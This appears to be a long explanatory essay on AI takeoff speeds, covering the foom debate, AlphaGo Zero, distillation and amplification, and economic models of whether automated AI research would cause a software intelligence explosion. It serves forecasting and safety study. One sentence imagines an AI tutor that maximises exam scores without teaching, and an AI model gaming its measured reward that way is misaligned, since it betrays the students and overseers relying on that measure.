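In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how quickly AI would overtake people. Scott Alexander summarises their positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected a gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, more compute and the AI's own contributions would make it vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years. People in the debate called this outcome "foom".

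Shortly after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the program favoured his side in three ways:

- **Human knowledge was dispensable.** Go players had built up their theory over centuries. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better.
- **The architecture was simple.** Hanson had expected strong AI to need many specialised parts from many companies, which would keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was a single network with a search, and one laboratory built it.
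- **The rise was fast without self-improvement.** In about two years, Go programs went from being no match for professionals to being far stronger than any human, just because people improved and simplified the architecture.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. But he reasoned that if progress is slow and piecemeal even for AI with human-like generality, it should be at least as slow for AI without that generality, whereas progress in Go had been fast.

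Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like sorting algorithms and linear regression, which also beat people at many tasks. Programmers have had such tools for decades and still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them. Hanson expected an AI with abilities as broad as the world economy's to need a lot of this complexity, so he thought one more tool was little evidence of when such an AI would arrive. He agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world put together.

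### How well does Yudkowsky's argument hold up?

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without human knowledge because the rules determine everything else about the game, whereas most subjects can't be worked out from a set of rules. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that someone who has never been to China can learn about it only from other people, and that a general AI would be in the same position.

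Another commenter compared how many games humans and AlphaGo Zero played. A serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000 games, and all the serious players in history might have played 5 trillion between them. AlphaGo Zero overtook them after 4.9 million games, a millionth of humanity's total but over 100 times as many as one player's. Professionals need so few games because they also study other people's games, work through set problems and learn from teachers. Accumulated knowledge is therefore very valuable to a learner who can't play millions of games, including an AI system in any field where practice is slow.

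Yudkowsky's point about architecture has held up better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI forecast *AI 2027*, commented under the post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. These models used a simple, standard design with a lot of compute and beat more specialised programs at many tasks. Their success is better evidence against Hanson's view than AlphaGo Zero's was, because language models apply to far more of the economy than a Go program does. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are also evidence against the idea that AI can do without accumulated human knowledge.

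The leads were also short. About seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Facebook had a Go program that beat professionals, and Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of its competitors. Leads this short could matter a great deal if progress were very fast, but neither lead was permanent.

### Crossing the human range, and accelerating

People cite Go as evidence that AI can pass quickly from below the weakest humans to above the strongest, and also that self-improvement accelerates. Go is good evidence that the range of human ability can be narrow, but it doesn't support the claim about acceleration, because AlphaGo Zero's learning process stayed the same throughout and its gains shrank from day to day.

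A steady rate of improvement can look sudden if the human range is narrow compared with the whole scale. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. After five years its IQ is 24, and few people outside the field have noticed it. It reaches 73 after six years and 219 after seven, so it goes from well below the average person to above everyone in a single year, even though its growth rate hasn't changed.

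AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in Go in under three days by running a finished method, but the field as a whole took 48 years. A program by Albert Zobrist could beat complete beginners in 1968, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Programs had reached the level of strong amateurs by about 2012, so going from there to beating Lee took about four years. General AI could follow the same pattern, with decades of research leading to a method that crosses the human range in one training run. AlphaGo Zero's three days are evidence about how long that run might take, but not about when researchers will discover the method.

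### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived the case for gradual change in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compares this fast but gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

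Christiano's main argument is that if someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one last year. So before an AI that is great at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it, which would already have sped up research and changed the economy.

Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers did not enlarge a plane that almost flew, and nobody had a slightly worse nuclear bomb the year before the first one. Human brains have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, so a few simple changes could make them much better at both. AI companies, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful, so they would already have made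 any simple change that helped that much. This reply is fairly strong about chimpanzees, but it assumes that the companies can find such changes by looking for them.

Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo as a sudden jump, and Alexander agrees that it was one. The record of games against professionals, who gave the programs extra stones at the start, shows how fast Go programs had been improving:

| Date | Program | Opponent | Extra stones for the program |
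|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun | 7 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 0 |

Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year between 2008 and 2013. At that pace they would have played professionals on equal terms in about 2017, so AlphaGo was roughly a year early. This trend is rough because it is based on single games against different opponents. AlphaGo looks much more like a jump when compared with the other programs of its time. In DeepMind's tests, a version running on one machine gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77% of games. Four stones is about four years of progress at the earlier pace. Some of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware, as it ran on graphics processors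 and most of the other programs didn't.

AlphaGo was therefore a real jump, but it came in a field with little money or competition, where a large company could suddenly invest far more than anyone had before. Christiano's argument is about things that many people are already trying hard to improve. As support, he cites the steady progress of chess programs, which had attracted more effort for longer. General AI now attracts enormous investment, so in this respect it is more like chess than Go, although a new method could still produce an unexpected jump.

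In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at about 8%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this twice as likely, the result should double the odds one gives his view relative to Christiano's, which is a modest shift from a single question. The result showed that progress was fast, but not that it was sudden, since DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold a year earlier.

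### Which other fields share Go's properties?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional card-game player, listed what made Go suitable for self-play. The game is bounded, has no luck or hidden information, and has one clear condition for winning. Fast simulation was just as important because it made millions of practice games practical.

| Property | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
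|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | The code is visible, but what users want often isn't | Yes, once someone has stated the problem formally | No |
| Known rules | Yes, within the program | Yes | Finding them is often the goal |
| Exact score | Partly, from tests | Yes for proofs, but not for choosing what to prove | Rarely; measurements are noisy |
| Fast simulation | Often | Yes, for checking proofs | In some fields |

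Running a program shows what it does, but it is harder to judge whether the program does what it should. A test covers only what its author thought of, and some tests, like the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified, reject correct programs. Self-play should therefore transfer best to well-specified tasks, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, and less well to designing a product.

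Formal mathematics comes closest to Go, since a proof checker is as strict as the rules of a game. But a step in a proof can introduce any new expression, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from. A theorem also doesn't get harder as the prover improves, as an opponent in self-play does, so problems of suitable difficulty have to come from another source.

The results in mathematics have nevertheless been striking. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century problem about prime numbers. Other mathematicians would have to check the proof before the problem counted as solved. Even a confirmed proof would be evidence only about mathematics, one of the fields most like Go.

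After Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Progress can be very uneven between fields, so we can't use fast progress in one to predict when others will advance.

Science shares the fewest of Go's properties. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a jump. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and DeepMind couldn't have generated that data by having copies of AlphaFold play against each other.

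Informed people have also been wrong about where the method would work, so we can use a list of properties to identify promising fields but not to rule out others. Under the same post, a commenter, gjm, argued that chess would suit AlphaGo Zero's approach badly because counting the pieces already gives a quick estimate of who is ahead and fast searching matters more. Less than two months later, AlphaZero beat Stockfish. gjm then estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, and that Stockfish might have done as well with the same amount.

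### Longer reasoning in place of search

The best argument that Go's progress could carry over to general AI comes from a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. Christiano proposed it as a safe way to train AI on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge:

1. **Amplification.** A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines their answers.
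2. **Distillation.** A new model learns to give the combined answer at once.
3. **Repetition.** The person uses copies of the new model to answer still harder questions.

AlphaGo Zero has the same structure, as both Christiano and Yudkowsky noted in 2017. Tree search amplifies the network, and training distils the result. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method with a neural network on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The network learned to solve them from examples of how to break them down, without being given the answers to the full problems. These toy problems were easy to divide cleanly, which is not usually true of research questions.

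Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, made the idea practical on a larger scale. They usually do better the longer they think, so long reasoning can serve as the search. Suppose a model's first guess at a problem is right 20% of the time, and its answer after an hour of reasoning is right 60% of the time. If developers train the next model on the successful reasoning, its first guess might be right 40% of the time, and an hour of reasoning would then build on better guesses.

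In January 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was valuable mainly as a source of training data for its successors. Whenever o1 reaches a right answer, OpenAI can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what is left. He suggested that people inside OpenAI might be optimistic because their charts had begun to look like AlphaGo's.

Toby Ord considered the same loop in a 2025 essay on inference scaling, which means giving a model more compute when it answers. He argued that much depends on whether companies use this compute to serve customers or to train better models. If they use it for training, it might only let progress continue at its earlier pace, or it might lead to a form of recursive self-improvement through distillation and amplification.

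*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes that fast progress can extend beyond games. In March 2027, its fictional company OpenBrain greatly improves distillation and amplification, which helps it build a superhuman programmer. In the scenario, the method had already worked for problems with clear answers, and models can now judge other kinds of work well enough to extend it to them.

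### What replaces the result of the game?

The main dispute is over the scenario's assumption about judging. Open-ended tasks have no equivalent of a Go game's result to correct the model, so errors can build up from one round to the next.

For example, suppose a model answers simple questions correctly 99.9% of the time, and each round of training lets it handle questions made up of two that it could already answer. After ten rounds, each answer depends on 2¹⁰, or 1,024, simple ones. If any mistake spoils the answer and nothing catches it, the chance of a right answer is

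$$0.999^{1024} \approx 0.36$$

A checker that caught nine mistakes out of ten would raise this to about 90%. So the method can work with a less perfect signal than Go's, but only if that signal keeps catching errors as the questions get harder. Experiments on smaller models are discouraging, since R-Zero's majority votes became less accurate with each round, and models grading their own answers soon ran out of mistakes they could detect.

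This problem may shrink as models grow, since larger models were better at checking their own work in some of those experiments. Also, a task without an exact score can contain many steps that have one. A research project might include code that has to run, calculations that a program can check and predictions that an experiment can test. Training on those steps should help with the project, though it wouldn't teach the model which project to choose.

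Distillation and amplification make it likely that some of the speed of progress in Go will carry over to programming and mathematics, and they may already explain part of the recent progress there. For open-ended work, the case for similar speed depends on judges that nobody has yet shown to be reliable over many rounds.

### The Era of Experience and Ineffable Intelligence

In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose a different way to supply the missing signal. They argue that AI systems will get further by learning from the consequences of their own actions than by imitating people. An agent would keep learning for months or years, and its rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or a student's exam results. Crouse (2025)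 notes in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* that the essay builds on AlphaProof.

Measurements like these are harder to dispute than a judge's opinion, but they can be slow to arrive and can fail to capture what matters. A tutor that maximises exam results might teach its students little except how to pass exams. Such measurements also don't make experience easier to generate in bulk, which AlphaGo Zero needed as much as an exact score.

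In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will have more in common with MuZero than with language models, but strongly disagrees that they know how to make it safe. In the comments, he adds that reinforcement learning has succeeded without human data mainly on problems that didn't need better algorithms. Landing on the moon at the first attempt would need an agent that can plan far ahead and learn from little data, and he thinks nobody has invented the algorithms for that yet.

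Silver left DeepMind to test his ideas at a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round in European history, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* (Kahn, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

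The company wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes it as a system that discovers all knowledge, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pre-training. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, so their account is not neutral. According to Constantin (2026) in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, Silver argues that language models can only recombine what people have already written, whereas agents acting in simulated worlds can discover new things.

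In September 2026 Ineffable was ten months old and had no product, according to Constantin. The main evidence for its approach is therefore still its researchers' earlier work, and that evidence is mixed. AlphaZero needed no human games, but three of the six people who joined as "cofounders" in September had worked on AlphaStar, which relied heavily on them. Learning all of science from nothing would require much harder exploration than learning StarCraft.

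The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI think language models can still improve a lot. These models are now also trained with reinforcement learning, so they combine human knowledge with their own experience.

Even Sutton doubts that simulations can be enough. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his view that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. He has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this. If he is right, an agent could become superhuman in Ineffable's simulated worlds as quickly as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, but outside those worlds it would still have to learn at the pace of real events.

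## How fast could copies of an AI researcher improve their successors?

A company whose AI could do an AI researcher's job could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and its software might then improve several times faster than it does now. Whether the pace would keep rising is much less certain, and depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how long each round of improvement takes.

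### How many copies could one company run?

Training a large model takes far more computation than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the number for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 couldn't do a researcher's job, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that can. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems their first developer could run, goes through his assumptions:

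1. Training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so the chips can do about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
2. The model learned from 20 tokens of text for each of its parameters (the weights of its network). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which implies about 500 billion parameters.
3. Running the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, or 10¹² FLOP. The chips can therefore produce 3 million tokens per second.
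4. A copy that writes 10 tokens per second counts as one person. That makes 300,000 copies.

(The essay prints the 6 in the second step as a 2, but only 6 gives 500 billion parameters.)

With these assumptions, the number of copies is 6N/T, where N is the number of parameters and T is the training time in seconds. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, takes 100 times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run. To train it in the same number of days, its developer needs 100 times as much computing power, which can then run ten times as many copies. Davidson projected 3 million copies for the next generation of models and 30 million for the one after.

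Ten tokens is about seven and a half words, a generous allowance for one second of human work, since people type about one word per second and read about four. The bigger doubt is how much thinking each token represents. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson accepted that an early AI researcher might need a thousand tokens to match one second of an expert's thinking. GPT-4's chips would then do the work of only 3,000 people, but that is still more than the hundreds who, by his count, were improving the best models at AI companies at the time.

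The estimate also assumes that the copies can use all the training chips, which isn't possible while the company is using those chips to train a successor. But a company with such valuable workers could rent more chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a much larger figure. In its scenario, a leading company at the end of 2027 uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

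### When does progress speed up?

A thousand times as many researchers won't make discoveries a thousand times as fast. To describe how research turns into progress, economists often use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,L^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

For AI, A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress 1.4 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make it 32 times as fast. The exponent φ is below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so each further 10% gain takes more work than the last.

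When AI systems do the research, their labour depends on the software they are improving. If the company's compute C stays fixed, a doubling of efficiency lets it run twice as many copies, so L = C × A and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda+\phi}$$

If λ + φ is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If the sum is below 1, the percentage falls over time. If it is above 1, the percentage rises so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date, called a singularity. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate of 100% a year, the singularity comes after 1/(λ + φ − 1) years, which is ten years for a sum of 1.1 and two years for a sum of 1.5. Hardly anyone expects real software to become infinitely efficient, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it hit some limit that the equation leaves out.

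Researchers often combine the two exponents into a single number,

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

which is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. It is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies.

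| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows down | 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows, but in the second row the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of copies writing them. If that pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would occur within eight months.

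The model probably overestimates how much a huge number of copies can do. It treats λ as constant, so doubling the number of researchers from one million to two million speeds up progress by the same proportion as doubling it from 100 to 200. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if the work divides into useful tasks that they can do at the same time and then recombine. Teams of language-model agents met a similar limit on tasks whose steps depended on one another. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion likely once AI automates research.

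### How large are the returns to research?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
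| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for algorithms in general is very rough because it comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer-science graduates. Image recognition is the most relevant field in the table, but its uncertainty range, 0.8 to 2.4, includes values on both sides of the threshold. That estimate also measures the efficiency of training a model, while the number of copies depends on the efficiency of running one. A preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

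Forethought raised these estimates to a range of 1 to 4 to account for better scaffolds and new abilities, which efficiency figures largely leave out. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, mainly because past researchers had more and more compute for experiments and the AI researchers in the model would not. Both adjustments are judgments, and progress could either speed up or slow down within the final range.

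Progress could be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that automated research could shorten this to one or two months. After that, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises 32-fold in 300 days. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 81 days.

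*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to make a more optimistic case for acceleration, one that doesn't rely on software alone. In its model, progress in one kind of research speeds up the others, and a richer economy pays for more of all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation where AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, a singularity follows within six years. Davidson and colleagues matched the simulation to recent trends in AI but call it simple, so it shows what modest automation elsewhere could add rather than predicting a date.

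Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips. The two loops with better odds involve factories, so each cycle probably takes longer.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation above assumes that every small gain in efficiency immediately helps produce the next. In practice, improvements arrive in rounds, because someone has to build and test each new version before it can do research. In August 2026, Ord showed that improving in rounds changes the conditions under which a singularity is possible.

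He calls the length of a round the generation time. Let gₙ be the length of the nth round and Aₙ the system's capability after it. Then capability reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} g_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad A_n \to \infty$$

For the total gain to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds must fit into that time. Otherwise, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, the total is finite too. The gains must also not add up to a fixed limit. This second condition is much easier to meet, since adding the same small amount in every round is enough.

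Shorter and shorter rounds don't by themselves meet the first condition. If rounds last a year, then half a year, then a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years. But the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability a millionfold. If they last a year, then a quarter of a year, then a ninth and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into 20 months.

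A shrinking doubling time isn't enough to produce a singularity either. Suppose every round takes 90 days, and the first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4 and the third by 16. The doubling time falls from 90 days to 45 and then 22.5, and continues towards zero. But capability is 128 times its starting value after 270 days, and it stays finite on every later date. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal result when improvement comes in rounds, though it is a rare special case in the continuous model.

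Some loops could shorten their own rounds, but Ord considers it very unlikely that any loop's generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that design faster chips and then run on them. Each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next, so if the first doubling took two years, they would reach infinite speed after four. But manufacturing new chips takes time, however fast their designers think.

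To see the effect of a minimum round length, suppose the first round takes 90 days, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and every round makes the system 1.5 times as capable. Infinitely many rounds would then take a total of 90/0.1 = 900 days. If no round can take less than 30 days, the eleventh round still takes 31 days, but the twelfth takes 30 instead of 28, and so does every round after it.

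| Day | Rounds, no minimum | Capability, no minimum | Rounds, 30-day minimum | Capability, 30-day minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 369 | 5 | 7.6 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 618 | 11 | 86 | 11 | 86 |
| 800 | 20 | 3,300 | 17 | 990 |
| 890 | 42 | 25 million | 20 | 3,300 |
| 900 | no limit | no limit | 20 | 3,300 |
| 1,265 | | | 32 | 430,000 |

The two cases are identical for the first 618 days, so an observer couldn't tell them apart during that time. After that, the system with a minimum grows exponentially, though still more than a hundredfold each year. If each round instead added a fixed amount of capability, growth would become linear. Ord thinks the exponential version is quite plausible. In his account, progress would start out exponential at human speed, accelerate for a period, become exponential again at machine speed, and then level off as the system neared some limit on capability.

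### Short loops run out first

The improvement loops described in earlier sections have very different generation times:

| What improves | Typical time for a round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A game-playing policy | seconds for a game, minutes for an update | AlphaGo Zero, about 22 minutes per update cycle |
| An agent's scaffold | minutes to hours | AIDE², about 2 hours |
| An existing model, through further training | days to weeks | |
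| A new base model | months | leading models, often about 100 days |

Short improvement loops can be repeated quickly, but Ord argues that they soon run out of improvements while everything else stays the same, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold can make good use of its underlying model, but it is still limited by what that model can do.

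For example, suppose the best possible scaffold would triple an agent's output, and each two-hour edit closes 5% of the remaining gap. After 100 edits, or a little over eight days, the agent has made more than 99% of the possible gain. Any further large gain requires a better model, which might take three months. Over several years, the agent's progress depends mainly on how often better models arrive, although the quick edits make each one more useful.

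In the AIDE² experiment, an improved agent reached good results sooner but got no further than the original, which is consistent with this. But the experiment didn't run long enough to show where a scaffold loop would stop, and a short loop might last longer if it kept finding new parts of the system to change.

### Does every successor need training from scratch?

If every real improvement needed a new base model that took three months to train, the generation time would be at least three months. In his talk, Davidson agreed that retraining would slow progress a lot, but gave two reasons why progress might still be very rapid.

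Many improvements don't require a new base model. Fine-tuning, a short extra stage of training, often uses less than 1% of the original compute. Improving prompts or scaffolds, or storing a model's weights less precisely so that it runs faster, often requires no training. These are mostly the short loops that Ord expects to run out first, so they could shorten the wait for a new model but probably couldn't replace one for long.

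The other reason is that a company can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten the training run. Suppose its researchers have made training 10,000 times as efficient. A three-month run would produce a model that would have taken 10,000 times as much compute under the old methods. A one-month run on the same chips would still produce one that would have taken about 3,333 times as much. When progress is that fast, finishing two months earlier is well worth the smaller gain.

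Forethought extends this argument over several generations. If training takes two months and then becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the next run to a third of the length and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. If this happened every time, the runs would last 60 days, then 20, then 7, and so on, for a total of 90 days. Forethought therefore expects retraining to delay the acceleration of progress rather than prevent it.

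But the research that makes training more efficient also takes time. A 30-fold gain is nearly five doublings. At one doubling a month, it would take about five months of research before a two-month training run, so shortening the run would save less than a quarter of the round. To meet Ord's first condition, the research, training and testing would all have to keep getting shorter. Training can't keep getting shorter forever, because a run needs a minimum number of steps however many chips it uses.

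The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens in the end. Retraining probably rules out a literal singularity, because it sets a minimum generation time, but it still allows growth like that in the example with a 30-day minimum, which would be far faster than anything in AI so far. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their training rounds take, since a falling generation time would be a better warning of explosive growth than a rising score alone.

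### Efficiency and intelligence

All these models describe how many AI researchers a set of chips can support. Ord calls the resulting growth in the number of copies a labour explosion. The models may underestimate progress, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. Forethought tries to include this by counting a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's output as doubling its efficiency would, but there is no agreed way to measure how much an ability adds.

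The shape of an improvement curve can depend on the scale. Elo is based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, so a program that gains 100 points every year improves steadily in Elo while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A true singularity would show up on both scales, since the logarithm of something that grows without limit also grows without limit. But it could be limited to one kind of ability. Even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a model that is good at tasks whose answers can't be scored reliably.

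The available data can't show whether r for software research is above or below the threshold of 1. Past research covers only a small part of the range the equations cover, and r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that any given chips can run. Near the threshold, even perfect data from the first few months would help little. If the first doubling takes 30 days, efficiency rises 32-fold in 141 days when r is 1.05 and in 162 days when r is 0.95. In the continuous model, efficiency becomes infinite on day 924 in the first case, while in the second each doubling takes longer than the last. Even in the second case, however, software would be about two million times as efficient by day 924. For anyone trying to prepare, the length of the first doubling and the later limits may matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

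## Would limited compute, data or feedback slow AI research done by AI?

Limits on compute, data and feedback would probably all slow AI research done by AI, but nobody has measured by how much. AI systems can already do some research tasks much faster than people, but most of those tasks have a clear score. There is less evidence of a similar speed-up in research as a whole.

An experiment in AI research can be much slower and more expensive than a game of Go. Each of AlphaGo Zero's practice games took about 84 seconds on one machine and cost about 60 cents at rental prices. A company has to train a model to test a new way of training language models. A test that uses 1% of GPT-4's training compute takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as much as AlphaGo Zero's entire training. The table is for a hypothetical company that rents 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second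 from each chip.

| | One practice game of Go | One experiment at 1% of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 84 seconds | about 9 days |
| Cost | $0.60 | about $400,000 |
| Result | a certain win or loss | test scores, which may not hold for a larger model |

The price of that one experiment would pay for nearly 700,000 games. Companies also run many smaller, cheaper experiments. But even a finished experiment can leave researchers unsure whether their idea worked, because a change that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one, and a higher benchmark score doesn't always make a model more useful.

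### More researchers, same chips

If a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a month, adding 90 researchers won't let it run more experiments of that size. If the new researchers can only wait for chips to become available, progress doesn't speed up at all, and economists would call labour and compute perfect complements. Labour partly substitutes for compute if the new researchers choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and find ways to make experiments smaller.

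A standard formula for this gives the speed of progress, Y, from the amount of labour L and compute K:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Today's values of L, K and Y are all 1. The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the rate of progress has a ceiling, however much labour the company adds. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

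| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, most rows have similar values, so the ceiling would be hard to work out from the early stages of automation.

### Do experiments set a ceiling?

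Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that limited compute, data or feedback might slow AI research done by AI, because machine learning is an experimental field and each new idea tends to need more experiments than the last. For ρ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, they used an estimate from American manufacturing equivalent to about −0.4. If AI research is similar, they expected any acceleration from software alone to end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself.

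Tom Davidson quotes their argument and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons:

- Studies of manufacturing typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold. Automated research could change it many thousandfold, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.
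- Those studies count extra workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them.
- A factory can't learn much from making a tiny washing machine, but an AI company can learn a lot from training a tiny model.

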